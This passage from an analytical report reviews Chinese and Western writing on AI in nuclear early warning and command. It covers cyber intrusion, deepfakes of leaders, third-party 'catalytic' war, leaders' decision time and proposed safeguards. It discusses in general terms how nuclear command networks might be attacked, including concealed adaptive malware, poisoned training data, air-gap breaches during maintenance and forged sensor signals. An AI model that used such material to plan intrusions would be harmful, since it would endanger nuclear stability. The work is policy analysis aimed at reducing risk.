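The two teams also found that each country could misread the other differently. Chinese experts believe that China is the weaker cyber power and assume American officials know it is not trying to disable the American arsenal, so they may underestimate how threatening Chinese spying would look in Washington. China has watched the United States use cyber operations against North Korea's missiles before launch, so it could take any intrusion into its own nuclear systems, whoever was behind it, as an American attempt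 to do the same.

China has more reason to worry about interference with its warning network now than in 2021, because an early warning counterstrike depends on that network working during the half-hour when incoming missiles are in flight.

### What Chinese authors add about AI

In October 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology argued in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* that AI-enabled cyberattacks could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they worried mainly about speed, because an attack might paralyse nuclear systems before the victim could detect it, identify the attacker and issue a warning. They thought this would be worst for a state that planned to launch on warning.

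The argument overlooks that leaders feel pressure to use their weapons only while they still can. An attack that instantly paralyses their force leaves them nothing to decide. A slower or partial attack is more dangerous in this respect because leaders can see that they are losing the ability to fire. Mere fear of an attack also creates this pressure.

AI's effect on the speed of a cyberattack may also matter less than the analysts suggest. AI mostly shortens the preparation, when attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them, and the final command to shut down a network was already fast. Attribution was already too slow to finish in the about 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive. Levite and colleagues note that even lengthy investigations rarely settle who was responsible and why.

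In a 2019 article that Su and Yuan translate in part, Luo Xi describes AI, cyber and nuclear weapons as a "new trinity" in command and control. Luo expects states to combine autonomous weapons with cyberweapons to attack an enemy's warheads, delivery vehicles, command systems and infrastructure. The software would conceal its own weaknesses while searching for the enemy's, so a technically advanced state could strike first and avoid retaliation. In 2022, Han Hongtao lists the same targets in nearly the same Chinese words, so the two passages amount to one claim.

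An attacker would find it harder to avoid retaliation than Luo implies. Even with a 95% chance of cutting each of three independent links between the leadership and the missiles, it would face a 14% chance that at least one survived. It could not rehearse on the real network, and a routine software update might fix the flaw it was relying on. However, the target state cannot see these difficulties and may fear an attack that the other side would never risk.

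Wen Lihao and Long Kun, the two PLA analysts who follow James Johnson's earlier article, wrote in June 2020 about how combining AI and cyber capabilities would affect nuclear security. The passage that Su and Yuan translate mostly lists benefits for a state's own forces. The subject was already being discussed in the West, where *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) had appeared five months earlier.

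Chinese engineers give more detail about the attacks, although they write about networks in general. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) foresee malware that adapts to its surroundings to stay hidden, programs that cooperate without central control, and code that evolves by itself. In NC3, better concealment would give victims fewer reasons to panic, because they would find fewer intruders, but it would also make them more likely to trust a compromised system.

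### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Most of these authors also expect AI to help defenders. Luo thinks autonomous systems could protect nuclear command from cyberattack and help it recover afterwards, and Han describes networks that would repair themselves. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* that AI is good at handling huge amounts of mixed data as they arrive, which detecting an intruder requires. According to Jamestown, some Chinese analysts foresee a race in which each state keeps finding flaws in its rival's nuclear systems and fixing those in its own.

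The attacker in such a race needs only one usable flaw, so the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender's AI finds and fixes 95. If the attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the defender fixes 99, the attacker's chance drops to 20%. The last few repairs therefore matter most, and they are probably the hardest, because defenders fix the easy flaws first.

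Better detection could also bring on the crisis that Levite and colleagues fear. For example, during a confrontation over Taiwan, a new AI tool might find code that a spy planted in a warning network in 2023. The code would have nothing to do with the confrontation, but officials would find that hard to believe. A government would do better to first run such a tool in a calm period, when it has time to investigate what it finds.

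### Flaw discovery in late 2026 and isolated networks

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson 2022) forecast that AI might uncover flaws unknown to a system's owners. By late 2026, AI models were routinely finding such flaws in widely used software, which anyone can obtain and study. But the software at the core of a nuclear command network may be old and custom-made, and a foreign military would struggle to get a copy for its AI to examine. An attacker who did find a flaw would still need access to the network, which militaries try to prevent by "air-gapping" it, or keeping it physically separate from the internet.

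An air gap makes a cyberattack harder but doesn't rule it out. Chinese scholars often cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Johnson argues in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that nuclear-armed submarines are most exposed during construction, maintenance and software updates, when outside equipment and code come aboard. AI could help an attacker prepare for such an opportunity, but someone would still have to create the opportunity.

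The systems around the nuclear core are easier to reach. Power supplies, contractors' computers and ordinary military networks are more likely to run commercial software, which an attacker can buy and search for flaws with AI. Attackers can also use each published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so an organisation that spends months testing every update stays exposed while it tests. Recent progress in AI has therefore probably increased the risk of intrusions into supporting systems, the second and third scenarios in the joint study, more than the risk to the core.

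### Deepfakes of leaders

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording made with AI to show an event that never happened. It reaches a government through intelligence agencies or the news. Nobody has to break into a network, and the satellites and radars keep working normally. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* likewise treats disinformation and cybersecurity as separate risks.

The 2021 National University of Defense Technology article describes someone fabricating a video or recording of senior political or military leaders and leaking it to another country's intelligence service. Johnson describes a very similar scenario, in which a state hires hackers to plant a video of a rival's commanders plotting a surprise attack. The article may have drawn on Johnson's work, as other PLA analysts had already done.

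A deepfake can change how likely an attack seems, but it cannot launch a missile, at least in the American system, where a launch order needs the president's codes. In the earlier illustrative example, an alarm had a 1% chance of being real in calm times and a 91% chance in a crisis. If a fake video convinced officers in calm times that a crisis had begun, they would give the same false alarm a 91% chance of being real.

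That requires the video and the alarm to coincide. If the system raises one false alarm every 10,000 days and officers believe the video for two days, the chance of a false alarm in that time is about 1 in 5,000. A deceiver could improve the odds by also sending false signals to the sensors, but that is far harder than making a video. Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs article, summarised in Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, warns about the combination of convincing fakes and automated early warning. The combination is dangerous, but a deceiver has to make the fake and the false alarm coincide, unless a warning model takes in public information and the fake raises its estimate directly.

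Governments can also check whether a recording is fake. Real preparations for a nuclear attack would probably involve more than a conversation among generals, and satellites might show that missiles and bombers had not moved. Officials could telephone the other government. But a secret recording is harder to disprove than a public one, because the people it depicts do not know it exists.

Fakes could do more harm by making people doubt true messages. A leader in a crisis may need to tell the other side that an explosion was an accident or that an exercise is only an exercise. If convincing fakes are common, the recipient has to verify the message before trusting it. A hotline with agreed procedures for proving identity would help more than software that detects deepfakes, because forgers can use such software to test their work.

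### Third parties and "catalytic" war

During the Cold War, some strategists feared a "catalytic war", in which a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many considered the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible, because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to provoke two states that have them.

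In one of Johnson's scenarios, a non-state group deceives two nuclear rivals at once. Each blames the other, and one strikes first because it expects an attack. In another, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and the rival's military presses for a pre-emptive strike. Jamestown reports a similar Chinese concern about third parties and terrorists using "smart intrusions" to sow discord between nuclear states, but does not identify who expressed it.

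Attackers can disguise who is behind a cyberattack. Levite and colleagues cite Russian hackers who took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. Investigators eventually traced both operations to Russia, but a government deciding whether to launch would not have time to wait for such an investigation.

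To start a nuclear war this way, the victim must also believe the deception, blame the intended country, fail to discover the mistake, respond with force, and use nuclear weapons, either immediately or after further escalation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of these five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the plot would succeed about 3% of the time. At 20% per step, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. A crisis would make every step more likely, so a third party that waited for a crisis would have much better odds than one that tried to create one from nothing.

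Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and that an attack on early-warning satellites or radars would probably be beyond less capable groups, but expects AI to lower that barrier. Johnson also acknowledges that defensive AI might expose a forgery in time, or that the two governments might clear up the matter privately.

In the two real incidents that Johnson describes, the deception fooled or alarmed some people for a while, but governments did not treat it as grounds for an attack. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the story as fiction. The following year, someone sent fake alerts ordering American military personnel to leave South Korea, and counterintelligence officials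 investigated.

Motive is another reason for doubt. A state that provoked a war between China and the United States would risk fallout, economic collapse and retaliation if either discovered what it had done. An apocalyptic terrorist group might accept those risks but would have fewer means of starting such a war. A third party with more limited aims, such as wrecking a summit or drawing one country's forces away from another region, would need only a few days of mutual suspicion. It might create that suspicion by leaving obvious traces of an intrusion for a warning crew to find, but it could then lose control of what followed.

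## Whether AI shortens or lengthens leaders' decision time

The best checks on a doubtful warning take minutes. An officer can telephone a radar station, an analyst can look at the original image and a government can call its rival, but only if there is time before the missiles land. Chinese authors disagree about whether AI would leave leaders more time or less, partly because they use "decision time" to mean both the time commanders need to decide and the time available to them. In Su and Yuan's summary of the literature, shorter decision time appears as a benefit of AI in the first sense and a danger in the second.

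The argument about nuclear warning mainly concerns the time leaders have. This is what remains of a missile's flight after detection, assessment, communication and launch have taken their share:

$$T_{\text{decision}} = T_{\text{flight}} - (t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{assessment}} + t_{\text{communication}} + t_{\text{launch}})$$

### The time budget

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites need 2 minutes to detect it, officers need 5 to assess the warning and 3 to inform the leaders, and the forces need 10 to launch after an order. That leaves the leaders 10 minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to 1 minute, they would have 14. These figures are illustrative. The table also applies them to a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, such as one launched from a submarine close to the coast.

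| Flight time | Assessment | Detection, communication and launch | Left for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute, with AI | 15 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Nothing (8 minutes short) |
| 12 minutes | 1 minute, with AI | 15 minutes | Nothing (4 minutes short) |

With these figures, AI gives leaders decision time they would otherwise lack only when the missile's flight lasts between 16 and 20 minutes. Even an instant assessment would add no more than 5 minutes. Leaders would gain 8 minutes without any AI if their forces needed only 2 minutes to fire, which is Bruce Blair's estimate for American land-based missiles, but missiles that can fire so quickly have to stay on high alert.

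A rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm a warning limits how much time AI can save, because AI cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. Suppose the radar first detects the missile 12 minutes after launch. If officers then need 5 minutes to assess the combined data, leaders have no time left to decide. If AI does the assessment in 1 minute, leaders have 4 minutes, or 14 if they don't wait for the radar. Skipping the radar check therefore adds 10 minutes, compared with 4 from faster analysis. A government that wanted more decision time would be tempted to do both, but its leaders could then spend that time deliberating over a warning that only one kind of sensor supported.

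### Who uses the minutes saved

Horowitz argues that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the quick, intuitive judgement people fall back on under pressure and slower, deliberate reasoning. In the 30-minute example, leaders would hear of the attack at minute 6 instead of minute 10, and could still wait until minute 20 to give an order.

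But leaders wouldn't necessarily get those four minutes. Officers might use them to telephone the radar station, which would probably be the best use. Commanders might use them to keep missiles at a lower state of readiness, so that launching took 14 minutes instead of 10. That would make an accidental launch less likely, but leaders would have the same 10 minutes as before.

Staff could also fill the time with more advice. A 2022 article by Wang Yuanhang, which Su and Yuan translate in part, describes Deep Green, an American army project meant to generate several plans for a commander to choose from without having to study their details. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who spent two minutes on each of five such plans would spend ten minutes deciding how to respond, when the more important question might be whether there was an attack at all.

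Leaders might also not use the extra time, because an early, confident assessment can make waiting look like hesitation. Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan (2021) warn that AI could make military decisions too fast. This can happen even when leaders have enough time.

### The Chinese case for less time

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of CISS argue that AI can upset deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if it does not destroy a state's ability to retaliate. They write that leaders facing nuclear deterrence have to decide within an extremely limited time, which increases the pressure to strike first. They add that states may instead build more dangerous weapons to make up for weaker deterrence, and that the resulting arms race would force them to deploy unsafe AI systems. Su and Yuan, who translate the passage, date the report to 2019, which fits the founding of CISS better than Saalman's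 date of August 2018.

Leaders had very little time to decide long before militaries used AI. In this argument, AI adds doubt about whether their missiles would survive an attack. A short flight time also creates pressure to fire back quickly, which is different from pressure to strike first. The two are probably connected because leaders who doubt they could respond once missiles are in the air may prefer to act before the other side launches. If so, a faster warning system would relieve some of the pressure that Chen and Zhu describe by making leaders more confident that they could respond in time.

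Cai and Dai (2022) write that using or providing AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in a crisis could shorten decision time, raise tension and make unintended escalation more likely. Decision time could shrink on either side. If a state received satellite reports on an enemy's missiles every ten minutes instead of once a day, its leaders might feel they had to react to each report before the next arrived. The enemy might fear that its launchers would be found within the hour, and move or fire them sooner.

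In the same article, however, Cai and Dai expect enough nuclear weapons to survive a first strike and penetrate missile defences that no major power would have a motive to strike first. If they are right, leaders might rush decisions about alert levels or conventional forces but would have much less reason to rush a nuclear launch.

### The figure of 20 minutes to 20 seconds

Ding and Jiang write that a Carnegie Mellon University team, with US military support, used space assets, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In a passage about nuclear command, they use the figure to explain why commanders will hand part of their decision-making to AI.

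Their footnote cites Lee Hudson's "War Footing", in the October 2020 issue of Aviation Week & Space Technology. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes the same reduction in almost the same words and is probably the online version. It is about Project Convergence, a US Army experiment with conventional weapons in the Arizona desert, where Carnegie Mellon staff worked beside soldiers to make new equipment function together.

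In one test, satellites found enemy anti-aircraft missile launchers. A ground station in Washington state processed the data and sent a message to Arizona, where a cannon fired at the target. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the army timed the interval between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to engage. FIRESTORM software recommended which weapon to use, and operators approved the choice. The software also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have had to coordinate by telephone.

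The figure therefore comes from conventional targeting, not nuclear warning. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* describes the demonstrations as groundwork for using AI in brigades and smaller formations. The Arizona demonstrations did not require anyone to establish whether a country was under nuclear attack or to brief a president.

It was also an early result. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said the army had had "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in under 20 seconds, but called the technologies "very immature". According to C4ISRNET, the time depended on network quality and the number of steps between the sensor and the destination. Aviation Week reports that in one scenario a drone lost its communication link and the strike missed. The general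 who directed the experiment called the target-recognition software "brittle".

The army made the process 60 times as fast. The same speedup in the illustrative nuclear case would cut the assessment from 5 minutes to 5 seconds, leaving leaders just under 15 minutes instead of 10. Most of the 20-minute nuclear decision is spent on other steps, so the whole decision would not shrink to 20 seconds.

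The experiment has some bearing on nuclear forces, because faster targeting could help the United States attack mobile missiles. But the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away, and Chinese launchers may be more than a thousand kilometres from the nearest American weapon. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take about 67 minutes to cover a thousand kilometres. Saving 20 minutes on the order would cut the total from about 87 minutes to 67, which still gives a launcher more than an hour to move. Horowitz also makes the general point that an attacker needs time to pass on a launcher's position and reach it.

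### The Chinese case for more time

By contrast, some Chinese experts expect AI to give leaders more time to respond, according to 2021 work in the *Journal of Intelligence* cited by the Jamestown Foundation. They worry that leaders may receive too much information about an adversary's actions to decide quickly or well. They expect AI to help by screening incoming data, improving its quality and separating false warnings from real ones.

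Using AI to filter reports could save minutes without speeding up any sensor. Officers would need ten minutes to read 40 reports at 15 seconds each, but only one minute if AI discarded 36 of them. However, one of the discarded reports might have shown that the alarm was false, and officers who checked all 36 would lose the nine minutes they had saved.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, who warned that "intelligent" warning would make false alarms hard to interrupt, published their article in the same journal in June 2021. Its subject fits, so it may be the article Jamestown refers to, but Jamestown gives neither the authors nor the title. The journal carried other articles on AI that year, including Xie Qibin and Shi Yu's *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integrating into the U. S. Intelligence Community*, though an article about American intelligence agencies is a less likely source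 for claims about nuclear warning.

If it is the same article, its claims could both be true. A filter could give leaders more time by removing most false alarms, while officers could find it harder to challenge the few that got through.

Ding and Jiang advise China to improve its own warning and command systems, partly because they expect this to lengthen the decision window and so reduce misjudgements caused by haste. They do not estimate how many minutes China would gain.

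Ding and Jiang thus present the speed of AI as a cause of haste in the American case and a relief from it in the Chinese case. They have some reason to treat the two differently, since the American example concerns attacking targets and the Chinese proposal concerns detecting an attack. But better warning would give American leaders more time too, and Ding and Jiang do not include this among the effects of American AI. American planners might also see a faster Chinese warning system as preparation for launching on warning, which is how the Pentagon already interprets China's new sensors.

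### Three causes of haste

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three causes of haste as one:

- **Faster weapons** reduce the flight time. A missile fired from nearby has the same effect, as SIPRI points out in the case of India and Pakistan. Faster analysis can recover a few minutes, but not if the flight is shorter than the time needed to launch.
- **Faster analysis** reduces the assessment time. By itself this gives leaders more time, and it causes haste only if people then expect a faster decision.
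- **Fear that the other side decides faster** can make leaders hurry before anyone has launched a missile. They set their own deadline according to how quickly they think the enemy could act.

Fear of the other side's speed can grow without any change in the weapons. Suppose two states each need 60 minutes to make and carry out a decision, and each in turn plans to be 5 minutes faster than the other. After ten steps, one would be down to 10 minutes. Better warning would do little to stop this, because each state would fear an attack that had not begun.

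Western authors give these causes different weight. SIPRI's June 2025 paper on AI outside nuclear systems warns that decision-support tools and automated forces could push leaders to react faster and leave them less time to decide in a conventional war, making misperception and overreaction more likely. This resembles Cai and Dai's argument about surveillance, and it could be true even if AI improved nuclear warning.

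Johnson is more concerned with how decision-support tools affect judgement, and argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that they will be destabilising if planners come to see them as a cure for human fallibility. On that view, an extra four minutes would help little if leaders spent them reading a machine's advice instead of questioning it.

Horowitz argues that faster detection could give leaders more time, but that a faster conventional war could make them fear losing before they had time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning, or by authorising commanders in advance to fire. But Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

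Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War*, agree that AI speeds up conventional war by accelerating the Boyd cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. But they think nuclear stability will last, because AI cannot fundamentally change how well major powers' nuclear weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets.

### Why forces that survive give leaders more time

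The time limit applies only if leaders want to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. A state that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate can wait until explosions confirm that the attack was real. Its leaders might then have hours or days to decide, depending on how long they, their communications and their weapons survive. A pledge of no first use encourages this plan, since a launch on a false alarm would break the pledge.

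The pledge gives leaders little extra time unless enough weapons would survive an attack. If an attack destroyed 90% of China's roughly 620 warheads, about 62 would be left, which could still devastate an enemy's largest cities. Leaders who expected that outcome could wait to find out whether a doubtful alarm was real. If the attack destroyed 99%, about six would be left, and missile defences might stop those. Leaders who expected this would have a strong reason to fire on warning, despite the pledge.

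Even with survivable missiles, leaders would feel pressure to order a launch early, or to let someone else order it, if they expected to die in the first minutes of an attack or to lose contact with their forces. Protected command posts and several independent communication links therefore affect decision time as much as the missiles do.

Horowitz considers a state's confidence that it can retaliate the most important factor in how it will use AI. States that trust their forces to survive have less reason to take risks with AI for speed, while those that feel vulnerable may find automation more tempting. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet to test this.

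Chinese authors disagree about how well China's forces would survive. Chen, Ge and Song think AI-driven surveillance could let an advanced state find and destroy mobile and hidden launchers, perhaps in a single strike. Jia and Wang argued in 2020 that this is much harder in practice than in theory. The Jamestown Foundation reports an argument, probably by Jia and Wang, that appeared in their journal that year. It holds that drones with conventional explosives do little damage to hardened silos, and that oceans and mountain caves protect submarines and mobile launchers. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure but thinks smaller ones may become more vulnerable. It thinks worry about this probably helps explain China's nuclear build-up.

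This disagreement matters more for decision time than the speed of analysis does. In the illustrative case, AI gives leaders four extra minutes before impact. But if leaders also came to believe, because of AI, that their missiles would not survive, they could no longer wait until after impact to decide, which could have given them hours.

An early warning counterstrike again imposes a time limit, because China must launch its missiles before the first incoming warhead explodes. According to the Pentagon's reported figures, an alert reaches a Chinese command centre three to four minutes after an attacking missile is launched. If the flight takes 30 minutes, about 26 minutes remain to assess the alert, inform the leadership, decide and launch. The automated part already appears to be quick, so AI could save more time in assessing the alert than in issuing it.

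Jamestown argues that China's move toward launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI to process warning data. If so, the choice of posture creates the time pressure, and China's use of AI is partly a response to that pressure.

In June 2025, SIPRI still listed China among the states that would take longer to launch, because China had a no-first-use policy and typically kept warheads apart from missiles. It considered such states less exposed to escalation through misjudgement than Russia and the United States, which can fire within minutes. That reasoning no longer covers the missiles in China's new silos if they now carry warheads. SIPRI also notes that China may require a collective body to authorise nuclear use. A group might catch a mistake that one leader would miss, but convening it would use some of the 26 minutes.

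A state that can launch on warning does not have to do so. Missiles in silos are the most exposed because an enemy knows where they are, and leaders may feel they must fire them before they are destroyed. Mobile missiles and submarines are harder to destroy. If Chinese leaders were confident that enough of these would survive an attack, they could decline to fire on a doubtful warning and accept the risk of losing the silos.

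## Which proposed remedies address which risk

Experts have proposed many remedies for the risks of AI in nuclear warning, but each addresses only some of those risks.

| Remedy | Main risk it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve any launch | A machine launching on its own | False or forged warnings that the person believes |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | Over-trust in AI, misclassification, poisoned data | Forged sensor signals, faults in ordinary equipment |
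| No attacks on nuclear systems | Intrusion, and haste caused by fear of it | Accidents, spying |
| Hotlines and incident channels | Misread intrusions, deepfakes | Alarms that leave only minutes to decide |
| Testing and fail-safe reviews | False alarms, over-trust | Causes that nobody thought to test |
| No nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms | Loss of control over a weapon | Everything that can go wrong with a warning |
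| No launch on warning | Haste, and the harm a false alarm can do | Fear that forces or leaders will not survive |

### Human control of the launch decision

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) quote the White House account of the meeting in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the SIPRI report on possible rules. According to that account, the presidents also stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" and committed to developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way. The account does not define human control or list the systems that must be under it.

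The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would still allow a model to detect, assess and report an attack. France, Britain and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, which also covers actions that inform the decision.

A leader can make the wrong decision for good reasons if the warning is false. Suppose an alarm during a crisis has a 50% chance of being real. Without other evidence, the leader can't tell whether it is. Now suppose an officer checks it against a separate source that exposes 95% of false alarms and wrongly rules out 5% of real ones. An alarm that passes this check is 95% likely to be real. The improvement comes entirely from the extra evidence. If a forger had spoofed the second source too, the chance would still be about 50%, however carefully the leader thought about it.

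Human control stops a machine from launching by itself and gives someone like Petrov the chance to doubt an alarm. Ding and Jiang go further and propose several layers of human supervision for every launch decision. But they also expect the final human decision to depend on the AI's judgement, so their remedy relies on people they expect to defer to the AI. If three officers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a false alarm, all three would miss it one time in eight. If they all read the same convincing summary and had nothing to check it against, the second and third officers would add very little protection.

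Su and colleagues warn that a promise of human control may give no meaningful protection without working definitions and technical benchmarks. The UN debate on autonomous weapons offers a starting point for these. Many governments there want operators to have enough information about the system and the situation, and to be able to interrupt the system or switch it off. For a warning centre, this could mean that officers see each sensor's reading separately and can keep working without the model.

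Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle that a human must make any decision to use them. They fear it makes nuclear use look legitimate as long as a human orders it. Because of such objections, the United States left the principle out of the 2023 declaration on military AI that it asked other countries to support.

### From the Lima statement to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Lima meeting. After Xi met Donald Trump in Busan in 2025, both countries said they would pursue cooperation on AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xiao and colleagues published their collection the following month and give no date or agenda for these talks. None of their five essays discusses missile warning.

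In that collection, Sun Chenghao proposes building on the Lima statement by asking Britain, France and Russia to join it, and perhaps later extending it to the most destructive conventional weapons. Sun also suggests dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps of deployment and decision, then looking for the risks in each, which could bring warning into the discussion. But Sun advises against starting with detailed military talks, because nuclear weapons are so secret and the two sides trust each other so little. Warning systems are among the most secret parts of a nuclear force, so they would probably come up late.

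Unofficial dialogue has continued in the meantime. CISS and the Brookings Institution have published an interim report on their 14 rounds of talks, and each has issued three glossaries of AI terms. CISS does not say whether any of these publications covers nuclear warning. Xiao's list of topics American and Chinese experts have discussed includes loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, terminology and confidence-building, but not nuclear weapons.

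This subject needs glossaries. According to Su and colleagues, Chinese writers use "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for the software of command systems, while the American definition includes knowing what is happening, and therefore warning. If the two governments signed a promise about nuclear command and control, American officials might think it covered warning models while Chinese officials thought it did not.

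China's most authoritative recent text on the subject is its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025. Jiang Tianjiao, who co-wrote the article with Ding, reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that it is the first to give a chapter to governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. In the white paper, the government argues that military uses of these technologies, together with better missile defences, are changing the balance between attack and defence and causing new shocks to strategic stability. Jiang sees the chapter as a sign that China will be more active in arms control for new technologies.

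Jiang's summary mentions no limit on AI in nuclear warning. The white paper's call for early warning, which Saalman noted, suggests that Beijing wants to strengthen warning. An earlier official paper, from 2021, does call for people to control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time, but Su and Yuan point out that it does not explicitly apply this to nuclear weapons.

### A ban on AI in nuclear command and control

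Long Kun and Xu Nengwu propose the strictest rule. In a 2022 article, partly translated by Su and Yuan, they urge nuclear powers to sign agreements as soon as possible to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. People would control every launch platform, and no unmanned vehicle with AI would carry nuclear weapons. In 2020, Long and Wen Lihao had described how AI could improve nuclear command and control systems.

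If the ban covered warning systems, there would be no warning model for officers to defer to or for anyone to corrupt with poisoned training data. Engineers would also find it easier to explain a fault, and so be less likely to blame a cyberattack. But the ban would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and would not stop forged radar echoes. It would also prohibit models that filter out sunlit cloud, and it would not cover the intelligence systems outside nuclear command that shape what leaders believe before an alarm.

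Ding and Jiang recommend nearly the opposite for China. They want it to use AI to improve its warning and command systems. The two proposals conflict on command, and they are compatible on warning only if "command and control" excludes it. Sun is closer to Ding and Jiang. Sun thinks a complete ban is unrealistic and argues that the two governments should consider the benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems.

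In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun argue that a ban would be hard to get because arms control tends to succeed when a weapon has limited military value and terrible effects, and to fail when it could decide a war. A government that believes AI will help it detect an attack in time has a strong reason to refuse a ban.

A narrower rule might be easier to accept. For example, the two governments could allow models to flag a detection as possible sunlight, but forbid them to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment. This would keep most of the benefit of filtering while keeping the two sensors independent. It would also be the kind of specific red line Sun wants the two governments to look for.

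### Promises not to attack nuclear systems

In a 2019 article, Luo Xi argued that nuclear powers should specify what their autonomous weapons may attack, and in particular should rule out starting an attack on another state's nuclear infrastructure. Zhang and Du would also protect satellites and other space assets. Protecting satellites matters to China because its few warning satellites would be an obvious target.

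Jiang applies the idea to AI by proposing that China and the United States promise not to attack the AI in each other's NC3, whether by hacking it or by poisoning its data. Jiang acknowledges that the networks may be widely spread and include civilian and dual-use parts, so the two sides would first have to agree on which parts not to attack. That might require each to tell the other where its nuclear networks run, which would help an attacker.

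Such promises would reduce the fear of being blinded or cut off, which is one cause of haste. They would not address accidents or over-trust, and they might not stop spying, which a victim can mistake for preparation to attack.

Some of the proposed remedies also conflict with other things that Chinese authors recommend. Ding and Jiang suggest that both countries agree not to carry out "adversarial attacks" on nuclear AI systems. That term can include disguising an object so that a model misclassifies it, which would rule out some of the concealment they describe for China. If China painted a launcher with a pattern that made an American model misclassify it, American officials could call this an adversarial attack even though Chinese officials would consider it camouflage. Luo's rule would also restrict the efforts to weaken American nuclear command that Ding and Jiang describe, at least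 where autonomous weapons were involved.

A workable promise would probably have to allow camouflage but forbid tampering with the other side's computers and data. Such tampering could stop officers from detecting a launch.

### Channels for checking what happened

Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes a deliberately limited communication channel for establishing whether a dangerous AI anomaly was real, whether it was confined to one place or still spreading, and whether someone had disguised it. Officials would not try to settle who was to blame during the incident. Each side would send a short standard report with the time of the incident, the departments affected, any signs of disguise, how confident it was about the source, and what it had done to contain the problem.

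This suits the discovery of hostile code or a malfunctioning military system, because officials may have hours or days to exchange reports. It is less useful during a missile alarm. In the earlier example, leaders had ten minutes to decide, so a reply that took eight would leave them two. A denial alone would also be little help, because an attacker would deny a launch just as an innocent government would. Details that the other side can compare with its own sensor data, such as the time and place of a test launch, are more useful. They are most useful when shared before the launch, and Ding and Jiang recommend advance notice of sensitive activities.

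Dong Ting's essay in the CISS collection applies the same reasoning to fake videos. Dong recalls that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a crucial letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to decode. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the following year and first used it during the 1967 Middle East war. Dong thinks the hotline was valuable because it gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, and wants a similar arrangement for AI-generated material. A few hours could be enough to discredit a video, but a missile would reach its target much sooner.

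Dong also wants the two countries to be able to read each other's labels showing where content came from. This would help with material made using ordinary commercial tools, but a forger who wanted to start a crisis would leave the label off, and a genuine secret recording might not have one either.

Jiang wants new hotlines that would work in extreme conditions, such as after a nuclear strike or when a cyberattack has cut off power and communications. A hotline would have to keep working through a network failure to help during the intrusions that Chinese authors fear most. Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for military AI, which they think could be especially useful between India and Pakistan.

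### Tests, reviews and unmanned weapons

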